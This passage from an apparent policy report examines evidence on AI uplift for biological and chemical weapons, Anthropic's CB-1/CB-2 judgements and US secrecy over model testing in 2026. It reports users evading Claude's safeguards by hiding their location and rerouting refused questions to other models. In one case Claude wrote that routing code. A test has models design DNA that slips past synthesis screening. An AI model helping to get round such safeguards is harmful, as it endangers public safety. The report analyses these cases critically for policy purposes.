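| Test | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
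| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | not given here | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | not given here |

The comparison with experts slightly favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. AI made no clear difference on the last test in the table, probably because the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. This suggests that much of AI's help on the other tests came from finding and digesting the right source.

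Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the novices' score. People therefore lost some of the benefit by asking poorly or overruling correct answers. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This is worrying for the companies, although not mentioning a difficulty is weaker evidence than a direct test of the safeguards.

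### Why the two studies disagree

Differences between the models cannot explain much of the gap, because both teams used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Small sample size cannot explain all of it either, because the laboratory trial's main result would have been very unlikely if AI had multiplied success there by three and a half.

On a computer, participants could get credit for submitting the model's answer almost unchanged, whereas in the laboratory the answer was only the start of several days' work, and one bad step could ruin everything that followed. Test questions also come with the relevant facts already set out by an expert. A novice at a bench has to notice what has gone wrong and describe it before a model can help, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work.

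The groups that had only the internet also differed between the two studies. In the computer-based study, participants without AI hardly improved over time. In the laboratory study, they had up to 156 hours to learn from videos and their own mistakes. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Uplift is measured against what people can do without AI, so AI adds less when they have good alternatives.

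Neither study measures the risk of an attack. Zhang and colleagues left open whether their results would carry over to a laboratory. Hong and colleagues simplified some of the tasks and supplied the equipment and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain. But METR (2026), a research organisation where another of the trial's senior authors works, warns that such trials may understate real-world help, because participants can be slow to learn to use AI and others may later build better tools on the same models.

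### How much does hands-on knowledge matter?

Before these results, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey had argued in a 2025 RAND paper that standard safety tests understate the biological risk. They mainly disputed the belief that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge. They pointed to people who had carried out difficult technical projects without formal training, including a Norwegian terrorist who made his own explosives in 2011. They also argued that the steps needed to make a virus can be put into words, so a language model can explain them. They questioned three models released in 2024 and judged that all three could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. They also criticised the usual tests for overlooking help to people who already have some skill.

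In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera takes the opposite view, that laboratory skill comes from working beside a mentor and includes muscle memory and sense memory that nobody gets from reading. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that producing a deadly agent takes more than putting DNA or RNA into cells and hoping for a virus. According to the same article, a textbook alone cannot teach someone why a delicate experiment failed or how to fix the next one. Revill and Jefferson take a middle position, that information technology has eroded some parts of the tacit-knowledge barrier but not others.

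The trial supports Brent and McKelvey on one important point, whether lab skills have to be taught in person. Growing cells is a standard example of a task that supposedly requires a teacher, yet 55% of the internet group managed it without one. Five people in that group completed all the core tasks. The transcript analysis also supports Brent and McKelvey, because it attributes many of the failures to planning rather than bench work.

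The results gave much less support to the claim that AI could already guide a beginner accurately through this kind of work. The AI group did not finish more often, and its members received a lot of bad advice. Tests in which an expert questions a model can easily overstate how much the model would help a beginner, because the expert knows what to ask and recognises a good answer.

Brent and McKelvey's argument also does not show how much uplift AI provides. If tacit, hands-on knowledge matters less than people think, a determined novice is more dangerous than officials had assumed, even with only a search engine. The absolute risk is then higher, but the part that AI adds may still be small. An official who accepted this view would have a good reason to regulate the supply of synthetic DNA, but a weaker reason to make a model secret.

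Laboratory robots may eventually make part of this dispute irrelevant. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), researchers had an AI model write the instructions for a robot that joins pieces of DNA. They returned error messages to the model until the program ran, and the robot then produced the correct DNA in all three attempts. Someone with such a robot needs less manual skill for that step. But the researchers were not novices, there were only three attempts, and someone still has to buy and set up the robot.

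### Chemistry and the models of 2026

There is much less evidence for chemistry. Signature Science (2026), a contractor, says that it designs tests of both biological and chemical laboratory uplift, but gives no results. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, tests models and not the people who use them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an experiment in which a specialised model proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in six hours. Making a molecule takes much more than proposing it, and the experiment involved no novices. Officials also cannot simply apply the biological results to chemistry, because the two fields need different equipment and skills.

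The biological results quickly became outdated. As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial that gave novices 2026 models, so the evidence about those models comes from tests without human participants. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real research projects and asked each to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria that the researchers derived from the laboratory's own decisions. That is a poor score for a research assistant, but a novice copying published work mostly needs help following a known procedure, which is easier than choosing the next step in drug discovery.

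OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a more relevant set of 100 tasks that November. The tasks involve interpreting raw data from routine experiments, which is close to what the participants in Cambridge struggled to get help with. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory than at their desks. None of this evidence gives an uplift figure for a novice with a 2026 model. Together with the corrected mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues describe, it makes a figure above 1.4 likely, but how far above is a guess.

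### What an official could fairly have concluded

*The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that, by the end of 2024, a US commission on biotechnology had concluded that AI did not meaningfully raise the risk of biological weapons beyond existing sources of information. That conclusion became harder to defend in January 2025, when the *International AI Safety Report* found growing evidence that AI was lowering some barriers to chemical and biological weapons, and said that large-scale risks from near-future models were increasingly hard to rule out. It added that key evidence was confidential, so officials with access to it may have been better able to judge the risk than the public.

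When the designations began in May 2025, the most direct evidence was Anthropic's acquisition trial, which measured written plans. An official could reasonably have concluded that serious uplift was plausible but that nobody had shown it in a laboratory. That justified precautions and more testing, but only weakly supported secrecy.

The February 2026 result gave officials good reason to worry less about the models then under test. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. According to METR, the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' views of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and one another's predictions. They also thought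 that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, which is far more than this trial found. The result did not prove that AI gives no help, but it gave officials almost no basis for classifying a model.

By November the same official should have trusted the trial less as a guide to the models on sale, because the companies had released newer ones and the transcript analysis had given a specific reason to expect these to help more. The sensible response was to repeat the trial. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, a trivial sum for a government, but it also took four people more than a year. METR recommends running such trials every six months and suggests that government AI safety institutes could run them.

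Who runs the next trial will also affect whether officials can keep its results secret. Active Site's advisory board, which included national-security experts, approved publication after weighing the risks. If CAISI ran or commissioned a similar trial, an official could classify the results.

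## Biological findings in 2026 and the official response

The trials with novices give little evidence about people who already have training, money and a laboratory. In 2026 attention shifted to this group. Anthropic concluded that its best model could help well-funded teams of experts. In September the company described scientists in state-backed programmes who had used Claude for work that might also serve a weapons programme.

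### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic now has separate thresholds for known and new weapons. Its June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 defines CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. This is close to the 2025 trigger for ASL-3, but it leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons.

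A model reaches CB-2, the level for new weapons, if it can replace the rare human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing them. With such a model, a well-resourced team could design and deploy a new agent without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. OpenAI's framework has a similar upper level, called Critical, for a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

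A model that made a weapons programme's experts much faster but could not replace their best scientist would therefore fall short of CB-2. An official worried about a foreign weapons programme would also care about the extra speed.

### Mythos 5: close to the line

Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same weights, on 9 June. Fable 5 is the public version and has extra filters. Mythos 5 has some of those filters removed and was at first available only to vetted partners who defend important software.

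Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, as it had with earlier models. It decided that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this “a much less clear judgment than for previous models”. It also wrote that the model without safeguards “can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors”.

The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise about a crop disease. Six biologists with doctorates were each paired with a specialist in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, two of them world-leading, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days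 without AI.

Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but six teams are too few to be sure. If all six had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team also had access to the model, so the exercise could not measure how far behind the generalists would have been without it.

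Mythos 5 also did well on computer tests built with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. In one, models studied measurements of RNA sequences and designed better sequences. Mythos 5 matched the best of 57 people from the American job market for machine learning in biology. In another, models predicted which altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble properly. Misleading training data made earlier models do worse, but Mythos 5 coped with it. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement.

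The chemical findings matter because there is little other evidence. Chemical weapons experts rated the model's help at or near the level of a specialist, higher than the typical rating in biology. In a separate trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three used only the internet. The group with the model did significantly better, and the help was moderate overall. With only three people in the control group, one unusually good or bad chemist could have changed the result. The trial also provides no evidence about beginners, since even the "non-experts" had doctorates in chemistry.

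Anthropic concluded from two weaknesses that the model was below CB-2. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and mostly recombined published work. It also showed poor strategic judgement, carrying out plans after it had identified flaws in them and giving overoptimistic forecasts until someone challenged them. In another trial, five three-person teams used the model to plan catastrophic biological attacks on paper, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test any of the biological designs in a laboratory, so it does not know whether they would have worked.

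These are good reasons to think Mythos 5 could not replace a leading scientist, but much weaker reasons to think it would not help one. Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up expert teams developing new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. That assessment is more important than the CB-2 verdict for an official deciding whether the model matters to national security.

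Anthropic also admitted that a determined, highly capable state "could have a significant chance" of getting at the model's unfiltered biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. The company kept its security at the ASL-3 level, which was not designed to stop such an attacker, and did not think states were making this a priority. Still, the admission is one of the best arguments any developer has published for government protection of model weights. The Commerce Department did restrict both models that June, but with an export order.

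#### Who checked the judgement

Deloitte questioned the model, Frontier Design Group ran the rice exercise, and SecureBio and others supplied the virology tests. But Anthropic's own responsible scaling officer made the final decision. Anthropic names no government tester in its account of the chemical and biological tests, although it credits the UK AI Security Institute with testing the model's hacking abilities.

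If government staff took no part in these biological tests, officials would have a much weaker claim to the results than they had with Opus 4 in 2025.

### What ordinary users could not get

Since 2025 Anthropic's filters had blocked a fairly narrow range of help with known weapons. Fable 5 added a filter for advanced biological and chemical research, including legitimate research. If a question triggers it in one of Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers instead and the app tells the user. Companies that connect to Fable 5 through their own software get a refusal unless they have arranged a fallback.

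Anthropic acknowledged that it had put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the range of affected biology questions as “sometimes comically” broad. Users also have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Vetted researchers can apply to use the full biological abilities of Mythos 5 through a trusted access programme. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar vetting.

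Like classification, these limits make access depend on who is asking. But the company chooses who gets access and can change the rules at any time, and passing on an answer is not a crime.

### Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1

Opus 5 followed in July. Because it did not seem more capable than Mythos 5, Anthropic ran only automated tests, with no expert sessions or uplift trials. On these tests, it did about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better. It scored 0.59 on virology questions with images, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5 and 0.221 for human experts.

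Anthropic still judged Opus 5 the weaker model, largely because of how it handled long projects. The company gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a project designing 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. In one of its two attempts, Opus 5 produced 17 and gave up on part of the goal. In the other, it produced none and generated no output for the last eight hours. Both times it got stuck checking its own work.

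This is a plausible weakness, but three runs are limited evidence, and the Opus 5 runs used an early version of the model. As a result of the decision, Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same biological protection as the older Opus 4.8, without Fable 5's broad filter. Under the fallback rule, questions that Fable 5 blocks go to the most recent Opus model. If Anthropic kept that rule after July, those questions would have gone to Opus 5, which did as well as Mythos 5 on most of the biology tests.

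On 1 September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2. This time it used human experts, who scored the model's help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The median score in biology was 2. Of three chemistry experts, two rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's and the third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of the company's models a 4.

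Anthropic also repeated the rice exercise, with two specialist teams and three generalist ones. The specialists did slightly better this time, although the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The reversal since June suggests that the teams' ranking was partly luck. The gap was small in both exercises, which supports Anthropic's reading that the model makes up for much of the expertise that generalists lack.

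| Model | Date in 2026 | Judgement on CB-2 | Tests with people | Biology limits on the public version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June | Not reached, but close | Expert sessions, uplift trials, rice exercise | Broad filter |
| Opus 5 | July | Not reached | None | Narrower filters, as on Opus 4.8 |
| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | September | Not reached | Expert sessions, rice exercise | Broad filter |

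Anthropic treated all of these models as having CB-1 capabilities, and did the same with Opus 5.5 later in September. By then CB-1, like OpenAI's High label, no longer distinguished one flagship from the next. Anthropic was less worried about Sonnet 5, a smaller model from June, which it thought gave limited help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons.

In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers of the September decision ask Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run larger tests with people and commission independent risk assessments. They report that the newest automated CB-2 test dated from May. Their request is reasonable because the company that decides whether a model has reached CB-2 loses sales if it decides yes, and the decisive evidence has come from a handful of teams and a few long runs.

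### Five cases from Claude's users

All of these tests measured what a model could do for a willing user. On 10 September, Anthropic published evidence about actual users in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries.

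In May 2026, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that would make it more harmful. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell its models. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a service that kept no record of the conversations. Its developers also built a way to send questions to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them.

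Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Claude wrote much of the code that steered biology questions away from Claude, because the developers had presented this as a fix for excessive refusals. The research also continued, and Claude helped edit some of the results.

A researcher outside the United States spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning work on how a dangerous bird flu virus adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters kept this person on two of its weakest models. Anthropic estimates that the models gave limited help, mostly clerical work on data and study design. The research group probably had samples of the virus.

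One account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers. One of those customers used Opus 5 to write a complete grant application on how relatives of smallpox evade the immune system. This took about an hour and covered the hypothesis, experiments and statistics. The application's stated aim was to weaken a virus, and the filters let it through.

**Venoms and toxins.** In the last two cases, scientists in state research programmes used Claude to design new versions of natural toxins, mostly with medical goals. One scientist told Claude to describe certain toxins and viral proteins vaguely in official progress reports. Anthropic's filters mostly did not interfere, because the company had built them to stop beginners from making known weapons. Anthropic banned these users for being in an unsupported region.

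#### What Anthropic could not tell

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Klein, speaking for the company: “What we don’t know is if the research was meant to be weaponised”. He added that it was concerning for a military institution to do this kind of research.

Even a full record of a scientist's conversations might not settle the purpose of the research, because the same experiment can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and the scientist may not know which one the sponsor wants. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

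Some of the evasion is also ambiguous. Anthropic treats hidden locations and anonymous email addresses as warning signs, but any scientist in an unsupported country, even one working on a cancer drug, has to hide their location to use Claude. The instruction to keep toxin names vague is more suspicious, although a scientist might also do this to protect unpublished work. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

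The report is good evidence that scientists at state institutions want American models and can get them, but weak evidence that Claude has advanced a weapons programme, which Anthropic does not claim. Outsiders cannot check the cases because the report omits identifying details. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since the report supports its case for vetting users and keeping their data. Some headlines, such as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), emphasise weapons more than the evidence justifies.

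#### A company with intelligence of its own

Anthropic learned from its own customer records that a foreign military institute was planning to make a virus more harmful, and it published the finding. If a spy had learned the same thing, the government would almost certainly have classified it. Anthropic also shared its findings on the institute with government authorities. American officials could classify any copy they received, but they could not as easily classify the company's own records.

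Anthropic argues that AI companies will increasingly see threats that governments cannot. If so, officials may come to want what the companies know about their users kept secret, even if they have no interest in classifying the models. Publishing reports of these threats can warn other developers, but it can also show the people being watched how the company found them.

Classifying a model's test results would not have prevented any of the five cases, because the scientists were using models that were already on sale. Better checks on customers might have done so. Even restricting access to the weights would not stop others from training their own models on a model's answers. In the same report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese labs of doing this with Claude. Its research suggests that a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological abilities even if the answers contain little biology.

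### The reaction in the United States

The public debate after the September report was mostly about oversight. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports growing calls for the government to review new models and set safety standards, in place of voluntary consultations between companies and officials. CAISI was an obvious candidate for the job. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said the public needs to know that somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for “high-end national security risks”.

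Inglesby's proposal is in tension with secrecy. Officials could review a model in private and announce only that they had done so, but the public would have to trust their verdict without knowing the reasons.

National security specialists were also worried. Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey of more than 100 of them by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, in which 70% thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. Respondents were most concerned about less skilled groups and states, and more about pandemics than chemical attacks. The survey measures opinion, not uplift, but it suggests that the second step towards classification, in which officials come to believe a finding, was becoming easier. It doesn't show what officials would do about a finding they believed.

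Specialised biological models complicated any plan for review. In August, a Stanford team reported using one to design a synthetic virus unlike any found in nature. Earlier in the year, researchers from six universities had warned that developers often release such models without basic safety checks.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

American biosecurity policy has put more effort into controlling materials than information. The main example is screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which laboratories buy from specialised suppliers. In May 2025 President Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace a 2024 screening framework, but they missed the deadline. That July, his AI Action Plan called for every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders, with enforcement instead of voluntary promises.

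Screening works roughly like this:

1. The supplier compares the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins.
2. It checks who the customer is and, if the sequence raises a concern, whether they have a legitimate use for it.
3. If it still has doubts, it refuses the order and may alert the authorities.

A condition on federal funding affects buyers without federal grants, including terrorists, only indirectly, through suppliers. Universities are important customers, so a company that wants their business has to screen orders, and it will usually apply the same system to everyone. A private buyer can still look for a supplier that doesn't need university business, perhaps abroad.

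Controlling materials has advantages over secrecy. Instructions can be copied endlessly, but somebody has to manufacture each piece of DNA. A supplier can refuse an order without anyone having to decide who may read a paper or question a model, so screening orders avoids most of the free speech problems of the *Progressive* case. Screening also doesn't require a finding about a particular model, so officials can support it even if they are unsure how much AI helps a novice.

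AI could also weaken the screening itself. In a SecureBio test, a model must design DNA fragments that could be assembled into a dangerous virus but would get past the suppliers' checks. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 produced workable designs that passed at least one screening method for 2 of 10 pathogens, and that Opus 5 did so for 7. Neither model reached the company's lowest level of concern, which requires all 10, and the company doubts that the scores predict real-world success. It plans to stop reporting this test, which is a pity, because few published results bear so directly on whether the government's policy will keep working.

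Screening would also have done little about the five cases in the September report. A group that already has virus samples does not need to order the whole virus, and a state can make its own DNA. Chemical weapons need separate controls on their ingredients. Screening is best suited to the threat in CB-1, a person with modest training and no institution behind them. The well-resourced teams in CB-2 have more ways around screening.

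### Whether officials classified anything

No order classifying a model, its weights or its test results on biological or chemical grounds appears to have become public in 2026. Anthropic's publications are evidence against a broad secret order. In September, the company was still publishing its newest model's scores on virology tests and expert ratings of how much the model could help with chemical and biological weapons. It also named viruses that scientists at state institutions were trying to alter.

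A narrower classification decision would be much harder to detect. Officials could have classified their own analysis of these models, or their copies of what Anthropic told them about the military institute, without affecting anything the company published.

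## The June 2026 order on classified testing and the halt to public reports

In 2026, the US government's own testers stopped publishing their assessments of AI models, while Anthropic continued to publish biological test results. The halt followed Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June and which set up classified tests of how well models can hack. By 9 June, administration officials had reportedly told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to stop releasing its results.

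### Section 3 of the order

The published text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mostly about defending computer systems. Section 3 deals with frontier models. It gave the treasury secretary, the secretary of war and the secretary of homeland security 60 days to set up a system with three parts:

1. A "classified benchmarking process" measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers “as appropriate”.
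2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines when a model counts as a “covered frontier model”.
3. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose “trusted partners” who will get the model early.

The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait much longer. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days before public release. According to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, Trump put off signing in May, hours before the planned announcement, because he disliked parts of the order and worried it could hurt American companies competing with China.

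The order does not mention biology or chemistry. Only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be covered. Biden's 2024 memorandum included plans for classified chemical and biological tests, but Trump rescinded it three days after signing this order. Officials might still run biological tests on a model that is covered for its hacking ability, since section 3 does not restrict them to cyber testing, although the terms they agree with the developer could.

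The order also fits poorly with classifying frontier models. Section 2 directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered frontier models where appropriate, which would be hard to do if the models were classified.

#### Voluntary on paper

Section 3(c) rules out using the section to create “a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement” for new models. Several accounts nevertheless describe the review as mandatory. The law firm Ropes & Gray correctly calls the framework voluntary, but then refers to the 30-day access as a “requirement”. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writes that the executive branch is “now choosing which companies can release their products”. Both misdescribe the order, because a developer that declines to take part breaks none of its rules.

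Allen's point is partly about how the system works in practice, and he may be right about that. Ropes & Gray also expects that companies could come to feel they have to join a voluntary scheme. Section 3(c) limits only section 3, so officials keep every power they have under other laws. Companies deciding whether to volunteer have good reason to consider those powers, including those under export law, which the Commerce Department used against two Claude models that same month.

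#### What the order lets officials classify

Officials can classify the benchmark results because the government produces them, as it produced the results of the nuclear tests of Claude. The developer still owns the weights, and 30 days of access on agreed terms is a weak basis for claiming that the government controls them.

Because the criteria are secret, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will be covered, as Ropes & Gray points out. It also can't comment on the standard before officials adopt it, though it usually could with a federal rule.

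### The framework that officials will not release

Officials finished the voluntary framework around 1 August but have not published it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit for which Allen writes, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September.

At first the framework did not seem to be classified. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reported that the benchmarking was classified but the framework was not. A White House spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* defended keeping even unclassified materials private, saying that their being unclassified “doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone”.

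On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of them:

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
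|---|---|---|
| “Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models”, 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps secret, in this case a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers internal advice and communications with the president.

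By citing Exemption 1, the government is in effect claiming that the framework is classified. Perhaps it was classified from the start and the earlier accounts were wrong, or perhaps officials classified it later. No court appears to have ruled on the claim. The claim is strange for the 28 messages, because officials had already sent them to private companies. If the messages are classified, the recipients should have had clearances, and it is unclear whether they did.

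The first of these messages dates from five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were already approving partners for at least one covered model while still writing the rules. By the end of October they were treating the rules for reviewing models as a national secret, although nobody had reported that any model had been classified. All of this secrecy came from concern about hacking.

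### The instruction to CAISI

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that CAISI had stopped publishing its model assessments. According to unnamed sources, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told it to stop while agencies carried out the order. White House officials also told CAISI to remove its May announcement of testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies. Hindustan Times republished the article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

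A White House spokeswoman responded that Cairncross was doing excellent work and that the whole administration was cooperating, but the article does not quote her as denying that he gave the instruction. The evidence that he gave it is therefore fairly good, though it comes from anonymous sources and nobody has published the instruction.

Nobody has reported that officials classified the assessments. They seem only to have withheld them, which an administration can do without using secrecy law. If the assessments are unclassified, people do not need a clearance to read them, and a later official could publish them without first declassifying them. The government could not refuse a Freedom of Information Act request under Exemption 1, which covers classified information. It might still use Exemption 4, since a test of an unreleased model is likely to contain a company's confidential information.

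The reported reasons for the halt have little to do with any particular finding. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had pushed for security to play a bigger part in testing models. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over that testing. Others were annoyed that the order seemed to give a new group work CAISI was already doing. CAISI was also weak at the time. In April the White House had asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of starting. The halt looks more like the result of a fight over which officials should test models than of a considered judgement that CAISI's results were dangerous, though both could have played a part.

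The halt was supposed to be temporary, lasting while agencies carried out the order. The 60-day deadline in section 3 passed on 1 August, and that month members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November, five months into the halt, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the unit was still not publishing its research.

### Whether biological results disappeared too

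CAISI tests models for biological and chemical risks as well as hacking, and the reported instruction covered its model assessments in general. So a decision prompted by cyber capabilities appears to have also stopped the government from publishing biological results. No official is reported to have cited a biological or chemical finding as a reason.

The public's loss is harder to estimate. NIST's figure of more than 40 CAISI evaluations is a count of tests rather than published reports, and CAISI is very unlikely to have published its tests of unreleased models. Senator Ted Budd later cited two public evaluations, from September 2025 and May 2026, both of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

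Most public information about biological risk from American models came from the developers' own safety reports, which sometimes summarised government testing. CAISI would probably have published few biological results under its own name even without the halt. But the halt removed the prospect of an official report that might contradict a developer, which would have been especially useful for close calls such as Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2.

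The halt may also have affected what companies could publish about government tests. That might explain why Anthropic didn't name a government tester for Mythos 5's biological capabilities, but CAISI may not have tested them.

Officials may not have lost access to test results when the public reports stopped. In its May announcement, NIST described the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who give feedback on CAISI's evaluations. If the group still meets, an official at a security agency could learn of an alarming biological result that the public could not see, and could then argue for classifying it.

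### The arguments for and against publishing

Officials have said little in public to justify the secrecy beyond the White House's argument that national-security tests can contain classified information. A better case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. A good question about weapons can be hazardous because it shows what an expert thinks is important. Questions also stop working as tests once they are published. Max Fenkell, of the testing company Scale AI, says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models learn widely distributed tests and "overfit" to them, meaning their scores rise without a matching rise in ability.

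Published results can help attackers too. If the government reported that a model could break into a common type of software, criminals would know what to try. Defenders could use a few weeks of secrecy to fix the software, after which the report would do much less harm. This is a good reason to delay some reports about hacking.

Delaying publication works less well for biology. A developer can improve a model's filters, but nobody can fix people's vulnerability to disease in a few weeks, so the delay has no obvious end. Summary scores also reveal little. They can show a would-be attacker which model is better at virology questions, but developers already publish such scores. Detailed transcripts reveal more, and officials could withhold those while releasing the scores. Gray Swan, a private testing company, does something like this with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It publishes how well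 models' safeguards resist requests for help with chemical and biological weapons but keeps its test items private.

#### Senator Budd's objection

Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on 26 June (Budd, 2026). He supported the administration's efforts to protect infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise. But he objected to the halt in public reports, arguing that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had helped American businesses avoid DeepSeek's models by exposing their security weaknesses. Ending publication seems self-defeating if the government wants to persuade people not to use Chinese models.

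Budd asked only that officials allow publication "to the extent possible", which leaves room to withhold anything sensitive. He did not mention biological or chemical weapons. His argument supports releasing most of CAISI's work, but it gives little support for releasing a hazardous biological result.

#### The Federation of American Scientists' objection

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order's secret benchmark but does not ask officials to make it public. It mainly objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It also objects that the trusted partners have no published criteria to meet.

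The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

This is a sensible compromise, because it would let officials keep the questions secret while someone else checked their work. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors, and the centres already depend on the department's contracts. They would be independent of the AI companies but not very independent of the NSA's superiors. The plan would be more valuable for biology than for hacking, because a wrong verdict in biology is harder to notice. It would first need a biological benchmark, which the order does not provide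 for.

### DualChem: published results from a government partnership

On 28 October 2026, while CAISI's own reports were still on hold, Scale AI published a test of dangerous chemistry knowledge that the two had developed together. According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), the test came out of a research agreement signed in February 2025. Government experts advised on its scope and question categories. According to Fenkell, the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with.

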